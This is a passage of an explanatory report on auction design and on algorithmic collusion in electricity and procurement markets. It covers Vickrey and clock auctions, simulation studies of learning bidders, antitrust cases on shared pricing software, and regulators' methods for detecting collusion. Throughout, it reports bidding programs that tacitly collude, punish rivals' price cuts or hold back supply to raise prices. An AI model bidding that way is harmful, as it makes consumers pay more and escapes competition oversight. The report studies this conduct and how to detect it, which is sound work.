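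The Faroese bids show why an unpredictable quantity might work. Two companies bid over 8 kroner for a combined 550 tonnes. If the government had sold 540 tonnes instead of 600, the same bids would have produced a price above 8 kroner instead of 2.03. Buyers who could not predict the quantity would risk having to pay their high bids. They could respond by making high bids for fewer tonnes, but that would leave more quota for an outsider to win.

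There is little evidence that random supply works, and a treasury that needs to raise a fixed sum cannot easily use it. Uncertainty about supply also adds to what learning programs have to learn.

Supply or demand that responds to the price makes holding back less profitable. In the earlier electricity example, one owner offers at the $1,000 cap because the market needs 50 MW from its plant at any price. Suppose instead that consumers use 1 MW less for every $20 that the price rises above $20. At $1,000, the owner would sell only 1 MW. Its best offer is $520, at which it sells 25 MW and makes a profit of $12,500 an hour. This cuts the price almost in half, but the owner still has market power, and some consumers go without electricity they would have bought at a competitive price.

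A seller can offer fewer units when bids are low, as the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) does with its permits. Buyers who hold back then lower the price but also lose units.

### Reserve prices and caps

A reserve price limits the damage from low bids, whatever their cause. In the earlier example with two units and two buyers, each buyer has a private value between 0 and 100 and may bid zero for the second unit, so the seller receives nothing. With a reserve price of 50, in one equilibrium, any buyer whose value is above 50 bids that value for the first unit and 50 for the second.

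The second bid cannot raise the price, which is already 50, and it wins the second unit whenever the rival's value is below the reserve. Both units therefore sell unless both buyers' values are below 50, which happens a quarter of the time. Average revenue is 75, compared with 66.67 if both buyers bid truthfully with no reserve.

To set a reserve price, the auctioneer needs a reasonable idea of what the units are worth. A reserve that is too low has little effect, and one that is too high leaves units unsold that bidders wanted.

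A cap on sellers' offers works in the same way, by limiting how high prices can go. In one simulation of the British market described earlier, a low enough cap kept prices down even when one program controlled a large share of capacity. But an indispensable seller can still charge the full cap, and a low cap may discourage companies from keeping plants that earn most of their income in a few hours of scarcity.

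### How does Vickrey pricing make honesty pay?

A Vickrey auction charges each winner the value that its rivals lose because it took part. In the small three-unit auction, bidder 1 values its units at 5 and 2, and bidder 2 values them at 4 and 1. Each bidder faces a list of prices that depends only on the other's bids:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | 5 | 2 | 0 |
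| Price bidder 1 faces | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bidder 2's value | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Price bidder 2 faces | 0 | 2 | 5 |

For each unit it wins, bidder 1 pays the bid from bidder 2 that it displaces, starting with the lowest. Bidder 1 wins two units, displacing bids of 0 and 1, so it pays 1 in total. Bidder 2 wins one unit and pays nothing.

A bidder cannot change its price list. Its bids determine only which units it buys from that list, and if it bids truthfully, it buys exactly the units worth more to it than they cost. Bidding below its true values gains it nothing and can lose it a profitable unit. A program that knows its owner's values therefore doesn't need to learn anything about its rivals.

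*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) describes an auction that reaches the same outcome with a rising price. As the auctioneer raises the price, bidders say how many units they want. A bidder "clinches" a unit at the current price as soon as its rivals' combined demand leaves that unit unclaimed.

At a price of 0, both bidders in the example want two units. Each leaves one of the three for the other, so both clinch one unit for nothing. At a price of 1, bidder 2 no longer wants a second unit, so bidder 1 clinches it for 1. The payments are again 1 and 0. A bidder can't make its clinched units cheaper by asking for less, because it has already bought them at a fixed price.

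Clock auctions also have practical advantages. Winners never have to reveal the most they would have paid, and the older language models described earlier bid closer to their values than they did in sealed-bid auctions. Ausubel and Cramton (2004) note in *Auctioning Many Divisible Goods* that similar results apply when the auctioneer buys and the price falls.

These results depend on bidders knowing their own values. When one bidder's information would change another's estimate, as it might with government bonds, Ausubel argues that the sealed Vickrey auction suffers from a version of the winner's curse, while the clock auction may remain efficient. The clock auction's original rules need correcting even with private values. Okamoto, in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects: Comment*, gives a counterexample to Ausubel's claim that honest bidding by everyone is always an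 equilibrium at every stage, and modifies the rules to make the claim true.

### Why doesn't everyone use it?

Revenue can be very low. In the example, the seller receives 1 for three units. With the same truthful bids, the seller would receive 3 under the first-rejected-bid rule and 6 under the last-accepted-bid rule, although bidders would have reason to shade their bids under both.

Bidders can also help each other without hurting themselves. If bidder 2 cuts its losing bid from 1 to 0, its own result doesn't change, but bidder 1 pays nothing, so the seller receives nothing. Bidder 1 could do the same for bidder 2 in another auction. The earlier bids of (10, 0) from two buyers who value each unit at 10 are an equilibrium here too, and the seller again receives nothing.

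A learning program would get no signal that the second bid of 0 was wrong, because raising it to 10 would earn no more. None of the simulations described earlier tested learning programs in a multi-unit Vickrey auction, so nobody knows how often they would learn to make such bids.

The clock auction is also vulnerable to collusion if bidders can see each other's demand, because they can react before the auction ends when someone breaks an agreement. Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010) explain in *Collusion and the choice of auction* that, in theory, bidders always have an incentive to stick to collusion in an open ascending auction, while in a sealed first-price auction they may stick to it if the auction repeats and they are patient enough. But in their experiment, people were equally inclined to make explicit agreements in both formats.

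Vickrey pricing does not make an indispensable supplier cheap either. With the two 100 MW plants, suppose the operator counts each megawatt-hour of unmet demand as a loss of $1,000. If either plant were missing, 50 MWh would go unserved, so each owner earns a profit of $49,000. The owners no longer game their offers, but buyers still pay about $673 per MWh, exactly the average price under pay-as-bid, because both plants are needed to meet demand.

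In other markets, constructed by Caragiannis and colleagues, Vickrey pricing costs buyers more than even the worst uniform-price equilibrium, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of sellers.

### What mattered most when learning programs bid?

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) varied up to ten features of a simulated auction at once and measured how much each affected revenue. The auctions sold one item at a time, under first-price (pay-as-bid) or second-price rules.

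Some bidders used Q-learning, and others used contextual bandits (LinUCB and Thompson sampling), which learn the best bid for each situation but ignore that bid's effect on later auctions. The rest used budget pacing, which raises or lowers all of a bidder's bids so that a fixed budget lasts for the planned number of auctions.

| Bidding program | Strongest influence on revenue | Effect of four bidders instead of two | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
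|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, item always worth 1 | Number of bidders | +21% | +1% (not significant) |
| Q-learning, varying values | Number of bidders | +24% | −11% |
| LinUCB | Number of bidders | +57% | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | Number of bidders | +21% | −9% |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative | Size of budget | +54% | +9% |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral | Size of budget | +37% | +29% |

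Studies disagree about formats because they tested different kinds of bidding program, as listed in the last column. Second-price auctions did at least as well as first-price auctions with learning programs, but first-price auctions did better with budget pacing. Rawat doesn't try to explain the reversal, but the pacing formulas suggest a reason. Pacing programs change their bids to control spending and never test whether a lower bid would be more profitable, so they don't search for the bid shading that a first-price auction normally rewards.

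Where values vary, adding bidders should raise the price even if everyone bids perfectly, because the second-highest of four values is usually higher than the lower of two. With purely private values, theory predicts a rise from 0.33 with two bidders to 0.60 with four, so a higher price alone doesn't show that bid suppression has fallen. The first experiment is more informative about bid suppression, because the item is always worth 1 and two competent bidders should already bring the price close to that. Average revenue there rose from 0.73 with two bidders to 0.90 with four.

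Rawat concludes that the programs' settings matter little compared with market structure. That holds for most settings, including the learning rate, but the weight on future profit had the second-largest effect in the first experiment. Raising this weight from 0 to 0.95 cut revenue by an estimated 0.15 with two bidders but only 0.03 with four. More competition therefore seems to offset much of the harm from programs that give future profit a high weight. Those programs may or may not have been colluding, since Rawat did not test for punishment.

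Other design choices had mixed effects. A reserve price of 0.5 raised revenue by about 6% in the first experiment, but a reserve of 0.3 lowered it by about 19% with Thompson sampling, probably because more items went unsold. Q-learners paid about 9% less when they could calculate what every bid would have earned. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, however, that ability raised first-price bids, so publishing winning bids is not a dependable remedy.

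The ranking of formats also depends on whether revenue from the learning period is counted. In the second Q-learning experiment, first-price auctions raised 11% less once the programs had finished learning. Over all 100,000 auctions, revenue did not differ significantly between formats, because the programs bid more in first-price auctions while they were still learning. The median run took 89,000 auctions to settle, or about ten months if an auction is held every five minutes, so the learning period may matter more to a real auctioneer than the final result.

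These experiments did not include multi-unit auctions, neural-network bidders or language models. They show how strongly the ranking of auction formats depends on the bidding software, but not which format would suit an electricity or treasury auction.

### How much does one more bidder help?

In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) simulated the reverse auctions that the US Department of Defense uses to buy commodities and routine services. Each seller was a Q-learning program that had a cost of 0 and could see the previous round's bids. Sellers could bid in steps of one sixth up to a ceiling of 1, and the lowest bid won the contract.

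After 100,000 auctions, bids averaged about 0.60 with two sellers and about 0.33 with three. Tai takes 0.17 as the competitive level, so adding a third seller removed more than half of the excess over that level. In one run with two sellers, a program that had been bidding 0.67 would drop to 0.17 if its rival undercut it with 0.50. Tai says this suggests punishment, but did not force a deviation to test whether it would be profitable.

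The coarse price steps complicate the comparison because they make a price of 0.33 also a static equilibrium with two sellers, though not with three. If two sellers both bid 0.33, each expects to earn 0.17, and a seller who undercut to 0.17 would earn the same.

Adding a third seller also made learning harder. A program that tracks two sellers' last bids needs 343 estimates, and one that tracks three needs 2,401. Each program explored about 20,000 times in both cases, so some of the fall in prices could come from worse learning rather than weaker collusion.

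Even so, Tai's result agrees with Rawat's and with the earlier evidence from pricing programs and Faroese quota auctions.

An auctioneer can attract more bidders by lowering the cost of entry or connecting neighbouring markets, and it can limit how much one bidder may win. It should count bidders by who controls the bids. If ten battery owners use software that maximises their joint profit, they may amount to one bidder.

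### The designs compared

The table shows whether each judgement rests on a proof in a model, a simulation with bidding programs, or only an argument. The proofs hold under the conditions described above.

| Design | One-sided holding back | Tacit collusion | Slow or failed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, first rejected bid | Allows prices of zero (proved) | High bids protect a low price at no cost (argued) | Easy for buyers of one unit (proved); good revenue in some single-item auctions (simulated) |
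| Uniform price, last accepted bid | Prevents near-zero prices if there are enough eager bidders (proved) | Easier to sustain than under pay-as-bid (proved) | Small buyers also have to guess (proved) |
| Pay-as-bid | Lower worst-case price in electricity (proved); lower average price (simulated) | Harder to sustain (proved) | Low bids from some learners (simulated); wrong plants may run (argued) |
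| Uncertain supply | Makes protective bids risky (argued) | Makes it harder to divide the units (argued) | Adds another thing to learn (argued) |
| Price-responsive supply or demand | Reduces the gain (proved in simple cases) | Reduces the gain (argued) | Limits the cost of bad bids (argued) |
| Reserve price or cap | Limits the damage (proved) | Limits the damage (proved) | Raises revenue with some programs and lowers it with others (simulated) |
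| Vickrey or clock auction | No gain for a single bidder with private values (proved) | Bidders can help each other for free (proved) | Little to learn (proved); untested with learning programs and several units |
| More independent bidders | Weakens market power (proved in simple cases) | Prices closer to competitive (simulated) | Higher revenue with every program Rawat tested (simulated) |

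## Can regulators detect and prohibit collusion between bidding algorithms?

Competition authorities can act against companies that agree to keep prices high, and American courts have begun to decide when shared pricing software amounts to an agreement. It is much harder to act against companies whose separately trained programs learn to collude, because the companies may never have communicated and, from outside, the results can look like market power or scarcity.

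### Why does an agreement matter?

Suppose two power companies each train a bidding program to maximise profit, and the programs learn to punish each other's price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did. Consumers may then pay as much as they would to a cartel, even though neither company has made the other a promise or sent it a message.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Without an agreement, companies may watch their competitors and set prices accordingly. A judge can order two companies to stop talking, but can hardly order either to set prices as if its rival would never react. Restricting software is easier, because a regulator could order the owner to change the program's objective or remove one of its inputs, but Section 1 gives no basis for such an order unless there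 is an agreement.

When competing companies organise a cartel through a shared software provider, lawyers call it "hub-and-spoke". The provider is the hub, and its contracts with the companies are the spokes. These contracts are usually lawful on their own. The hard part of proving a cartel is showing that the companies also had an understanding with one another.

### Two American rulings on hotel software

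Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the Las Vegas hotels. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over about a decade and could reject its recommendations, although the guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate. The guests did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. They had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the court did not decide it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

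In July 2026, another appeals court allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) explains that the court found the allegations of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy plausible. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. The guests still have to prove their case.

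The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels*, says that whether a complaint survives increasingly depends on the use of confidential data. Courts are more likely to infer an agreement if each company knew that its data helped set its rivals' recommended prices.

The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, the rent-setting software company, also focuses on data. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and could train its models on such data only after 12 months. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) reports that a monitor would oversee the company for three years.

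Eschenbaum found that bidding software in Australia seemed to give weight to other clients' profits. Limits on the use of confidential data would not necessarily stop this, because a program could estimate those profits from published prices and bids. The same limits would catch a program that pools confidential data to improve its forecasts, even if it still maximises each owner's profit separately.

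A California antitrust amendment that took effect in January 2026 explicitly covers shared pricing algorithms, but it still requires either an agreement to restrain trade or coercion to adopt a recommended price. Consumers have since sued Marathon, BP and other fuel retailers under California antitrust law. They allege that the retailers handed confidential data and pricing decisions to the software company Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*.

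### Is the law broader in Europe and Australia?

European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser forms of coordination such as telling a rival about future prices. Companies may still adapt independently to what their rivals do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under its user's control, so a company can't avoid liability for an unlawful practice by blaming the software. The guidelines do not make tacit collusion unlawful.

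Regulators can more easily act against collusion through shared software. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian travel-booking platform sent travel agencies a message that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that an agency that knew about the message took part in a concerted practice, unless it distanced itself, reported the plan or otherwise rebutted the presumption. A battery owner might be in a similar position if it knew that its software protected other clients' profits, but an owner that didn't know would be harder to pursue.

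Australia prohibits cartels, concerted practices and misuse of market power, but no court there has applied these rules to algorithmic pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, Chan (2021) concluded that the law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the National Electricity Market. Chan proposed extending "concerted practice" to cases where economic analysis shows collusion and the company knew about it but took no reasonable steps to prevent it.

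If the law prohibited companies from knowingly using bidding software that colludes, regulators would not need to find a message or a promise between them. But a company could avoid knowing about collusion by never testing its software, unless the law also covered what it should have known. Regulators would also need economic analysis that distinguishes collusion from ordinary market power.

### What did the Australian study recommend?

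Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) examined the problem in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. They gave several reasons for thinking the National Electricity Market vulnerable:

- One megawatt-hour is the same as another, so sellers compete almost entirely on price.
- Power stations are expensive and slow to build. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the market's electricity in 2023.
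- Consumers respond little to wholesale prices.
- Since 2021, companies have settled at 288 prices a day instead of 48.
- Companies can see detailed forecasts every five minutes and pay to test bids on an offline copy of the operator's dispatch program.

The staff were especially worried about collusion in which each generator holds back a small part of its output. In their illustration, generators withhold 10% of the quantity in their seven cheapest price bands, which raises the clearing price. They call this low-risk because each generator loses little if a rival does not cooperate. But whether collusion lasts also depends on how much a generator gains by cheating, which the illustration leaves out.

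Fixed-price contracts reduce the incentive to collude. If a 500 MW plant has already sold 450 MW at a fixed price, a $10 per MWh rise in the market price earns it an extra $500 an hour, instead of the $5,000 it would earn with no contract. The staff expect this protection to weaken over time, because persistently high market prices would raise the price of new contracts.

According to the study, which cites a 1962 paper, uniform pricing carries less risk of collusion than pay-as-bid. Fabra's later theory, described in the previous section, suggests the opposite.

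The staff describe a policy "trilemma": waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may cost too much, and a general restriction on AI or pricing algorithms would sacrifice their benefits. They note that companies submitted well over a million bids in October 2021 alone. Eschenbaum has since tested battery bids without access to the providers' code, so some detection is affordable, even if its results are inconclusive.

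The study recommends publishing only the information needed for efficient bidding, and nothing that would reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate power. As illustrations only, it suggests delaying the release of past bids and prices, or publishing only the network limits that currently affect dispatch. It also recommends a joint working group with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER).

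### What happened after the study?

The study is dated July 2024 but appeared only in September 2025, as McArdle (2025) notes in *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper*. By then, the July 2025 disclosure reform had made data on batteries' stored energy public, which is close to what the staff had advised against.

RenewEconomy reports that a government-commissioned review of the electricity market, chaired by Tim Nelson, agreed that the ACCC and the market bodies should work together on rule changes for rebidding and algorithmic bidding. Ministers agreed in principle to the review's core recommendations in December 2025, according to WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025). There appears to be no public announcement that the joint working group was formed.

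The AER began revising its guideline on rebidding in March 2026 and asked for views on AI. It later postponed further revisions because the operator proposed to pause a related reform.

In August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin*, which is guidance without legal force. The AER expects bids made through a shared provider to be independent and based on each owner's plant, portfolio and commercial aims. Owners remain responsible for bids that break the rules, and a provider may also be liable if it was involved in the breach. The AER considers software riskier if it sends bids straight to the market operator without giving the owner a chance to check or change them.

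Fluence objects that today's bidding systems are fundamentally different from the pricing algorithms in the AEMC study. That is a fair objection to applying the Q-learning experiments directly to batteries, but it doesn't affect Eschenbaum's finding, which applies whether the software learned to hold back or was designed to.

### What extra duties do electricity traders have?

The European Union requires companies to notify their national energy regulator and the EU's energy agency, ACER, if they use algorithms to trade wholesale energy. The duty comes from a 2024 amendment to REMIT, the regulation against manipulation in energy markets. Companies must also have risk controls, and the regulator can ask for a description of their trading strategies and limits. Regulators therefore know who uses algorithms, but a company could follow all of these rules while its program colluded tacitly.

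Australia has no equivalent notification rule. Chan proposed one, but the AEMC staff doubted that companies could always say which changes to a learning program were worth reporting.

Australian owners must give a reason when they change a bid, and may not submit false or misleading bids. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) suggests that automated bidders record the event that triggered each change and the instructions the program followed. It says automatic logs would be enough if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs.

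These rules are better at detecting lies than collusion. A program that lowers its offer because a rival did can truthfully record that the forecast price changed. AEMC staff also note that generators may rebid because of subjective expectations, even unreasonable ones.

American grid operators test for sellers that withhold supply. A conduct-and-impact test compares an offer with an estimate of what the seller would ask in a competitive market. Under New York's standard thresholds, which apply outside its most congested areas, an offer fails if it is at least $100 per MWh or 300% above that estimate, whichever is lower, and raises the price by at least $100 or 200%. The operator can then replace the offer with the estimate.

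Such a test is designed for large abuses. The restraint that Eschenbaum found typically raised the Australian price by $1.28 per MWh, far below New York's threshold. The competitive estimate is also hard to calculate for a battery, because it depends on the profit the owner could make by selling later.

Other tests check whether the market could meet demand without a particular seller. These can miss shared control if they treat each owner as a separate seller. Suppose an evening needs 500 MW from batteries, and eight owners have 100 MW each. Without any one of them, 700 MW remains, so no single owner is indispensable. But if five of them use software that maximises their joint profit, only 300 MW remains without those five, which is too little to meet demand.

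### How can a regulator look for collusion?

The main methods need different data and fail in different ways:

| Method | Data needed | Possible false alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening prices and bids | Market records | Scarcity, shared forecasts, one company's market power | Small, steady withholding |
| Forcing a deviation | Working copies of the programs and a market simulator | Rivals that cut offers because their price forecasts fell | Joint optimisation by one program; high prices without threats |
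| Retraining a program | The same copies, plus training code and data | Profits missed through poor learning | Collusion that the new program learns to join |
| Reclearing with altered bids | All bids, the clearing program, cost estimates and each bidder's software provider | Hidden costs, caution, shared forecasting errors | Punishment by rivals; cases with too few owners near the clearing price |

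Screens for suspicious pricing are cheap enough to run continuously, but they can't establish collusion. For example, Renew Economy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that batteries set an average price of $478 per MWh in the June quarter of 2025, nearly three times the average set by gas plants. Any screen would flag that gap, but batteries tend to sell when power is scarce, which could explain the high price without collusion. Energy Consumers Australia's *Open market monitoring project* describes a University of New South Wales project with a grant of 185,000 Australian dollars to develop open monitoring tools for tacit and algorithmic collusion.

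The best way to detect punishment is to force one algorithm to deviate from its usual bids and see whether the others retaliate. But software that runs several owners' batteries as one fleet doesn't need to punish anyone, so it could pass this test while maximising the owners' joint profit. A regulator would also need copies of the programs as they were when they made the suspect bids, including what they had learned by then.

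The result of retraining depends heavily on the new program's objective. Suppose two programs collude by punishing price cuts, and a regulator retrains one against a copy of the other. If the new program is trained to maximize long-run profit, it may learn that cuts bring punishment and return to the high price, so the regulator would find no profit that the original program had missed. A program trained to maximize only immediate profit would undercut, but so would one retrained against a rival that had failed to learn, so undercutting would not by itself show collusion.

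Courthoud, whose work the AEMC staff cite, argues that regulators cannot ask companies to reset their programs just to check for collusion. Retraining a copy instead would leave the live program untouched, but the company would still have to hand over its code and data. Courthoud also shows that knowing which inputs a program receives may not reveal whether it can learn to collude.

Reclearing is the most practical method for Australian batteries because the bids are public and the clearing program can be copied. To test the method, Eschenbaum applied it to batteries with the same owner, which should maximise their joint profit, and it correctly found that they did. But the method keeps rivals' bids fixed, so it can't show how they would have reacted.

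A regulator could combine the methods by screening the whole market, reclearing the suspicious cases, and then demanding the software only where the results still suggest collusion. This would keep down the cost that worried the AEMC staff, but the later stages would not catch any collusion the screen missed.

### Which remedies would help?

**Counting capacity by software provider** would cost little and reveal concentration that ownership figures miss. Vorrath (2026), in *"Significant shift": Batteries are capping electricity prices*, reports that more diverse ownership of Australian wind and solar farms is increasing competition. But batteries with different owners may use the same software provider to bid. In the intervals behind Eschenbaum's main result, the provider's capacity near the clearing price belonged to an average of 2.2 companies. When a company held back supply, 83% of the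 profit this protected at other batteries went to other companies.

Capping each provider's share of regional battery capacity would be a much bigger step. Judging by the batteries whose software Eschenbaum could identify, a 30% cap would force the largest provider to lose clients in New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria. The study's 30% threshold refers to capacity near the clearing price, which changes every five minutes, so a cap on installed capacity might bind at the wrong times. It could also push owners towards worse software, though a wider range of providers would make forecasting errors more likely to cancel out.

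An audit could test whether bidding software bids for each client separately. The auditor could rerun one client's past decisions with the same price forecast but without the other clients' profits in the calculation. If the client's bids changed, the software had not been bidding for that client alone. Auditing just Tesla's and Fluence's systems would cover much of Australia's battery capacity. The logs that the AER recommends would help, but auditors would also need the exact version of the software that made the bids. An audit of one provider would not detect tacit collusion between programs from different providers.

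**Limits on published data** would make it harder for separate programs to detect and punish a rival's price cut. The limits would be less effective against a shared provider, which already has its own clients' data, and might give it an advantage over smaller competitors. Delaying publication would harm oversight less than withholding data permanently, because researchers and regulators could still recalculate the results of past auctions.

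**Requiring certain learning properties** would rule out some forms of collusion in advance. A regulator could, for example, allow only the domination-avoiding programs described earlier. But the guarantee holds only if every bidder complies, and it does not remove market power. The requirement also fits poorly with today's battery software, which mainly optimises against forecasts. An inspector would have to check the program's behaviour separately for different levels of stored energy and demand, since a bid that loses money when demand is low may be the best one available during a shortage.
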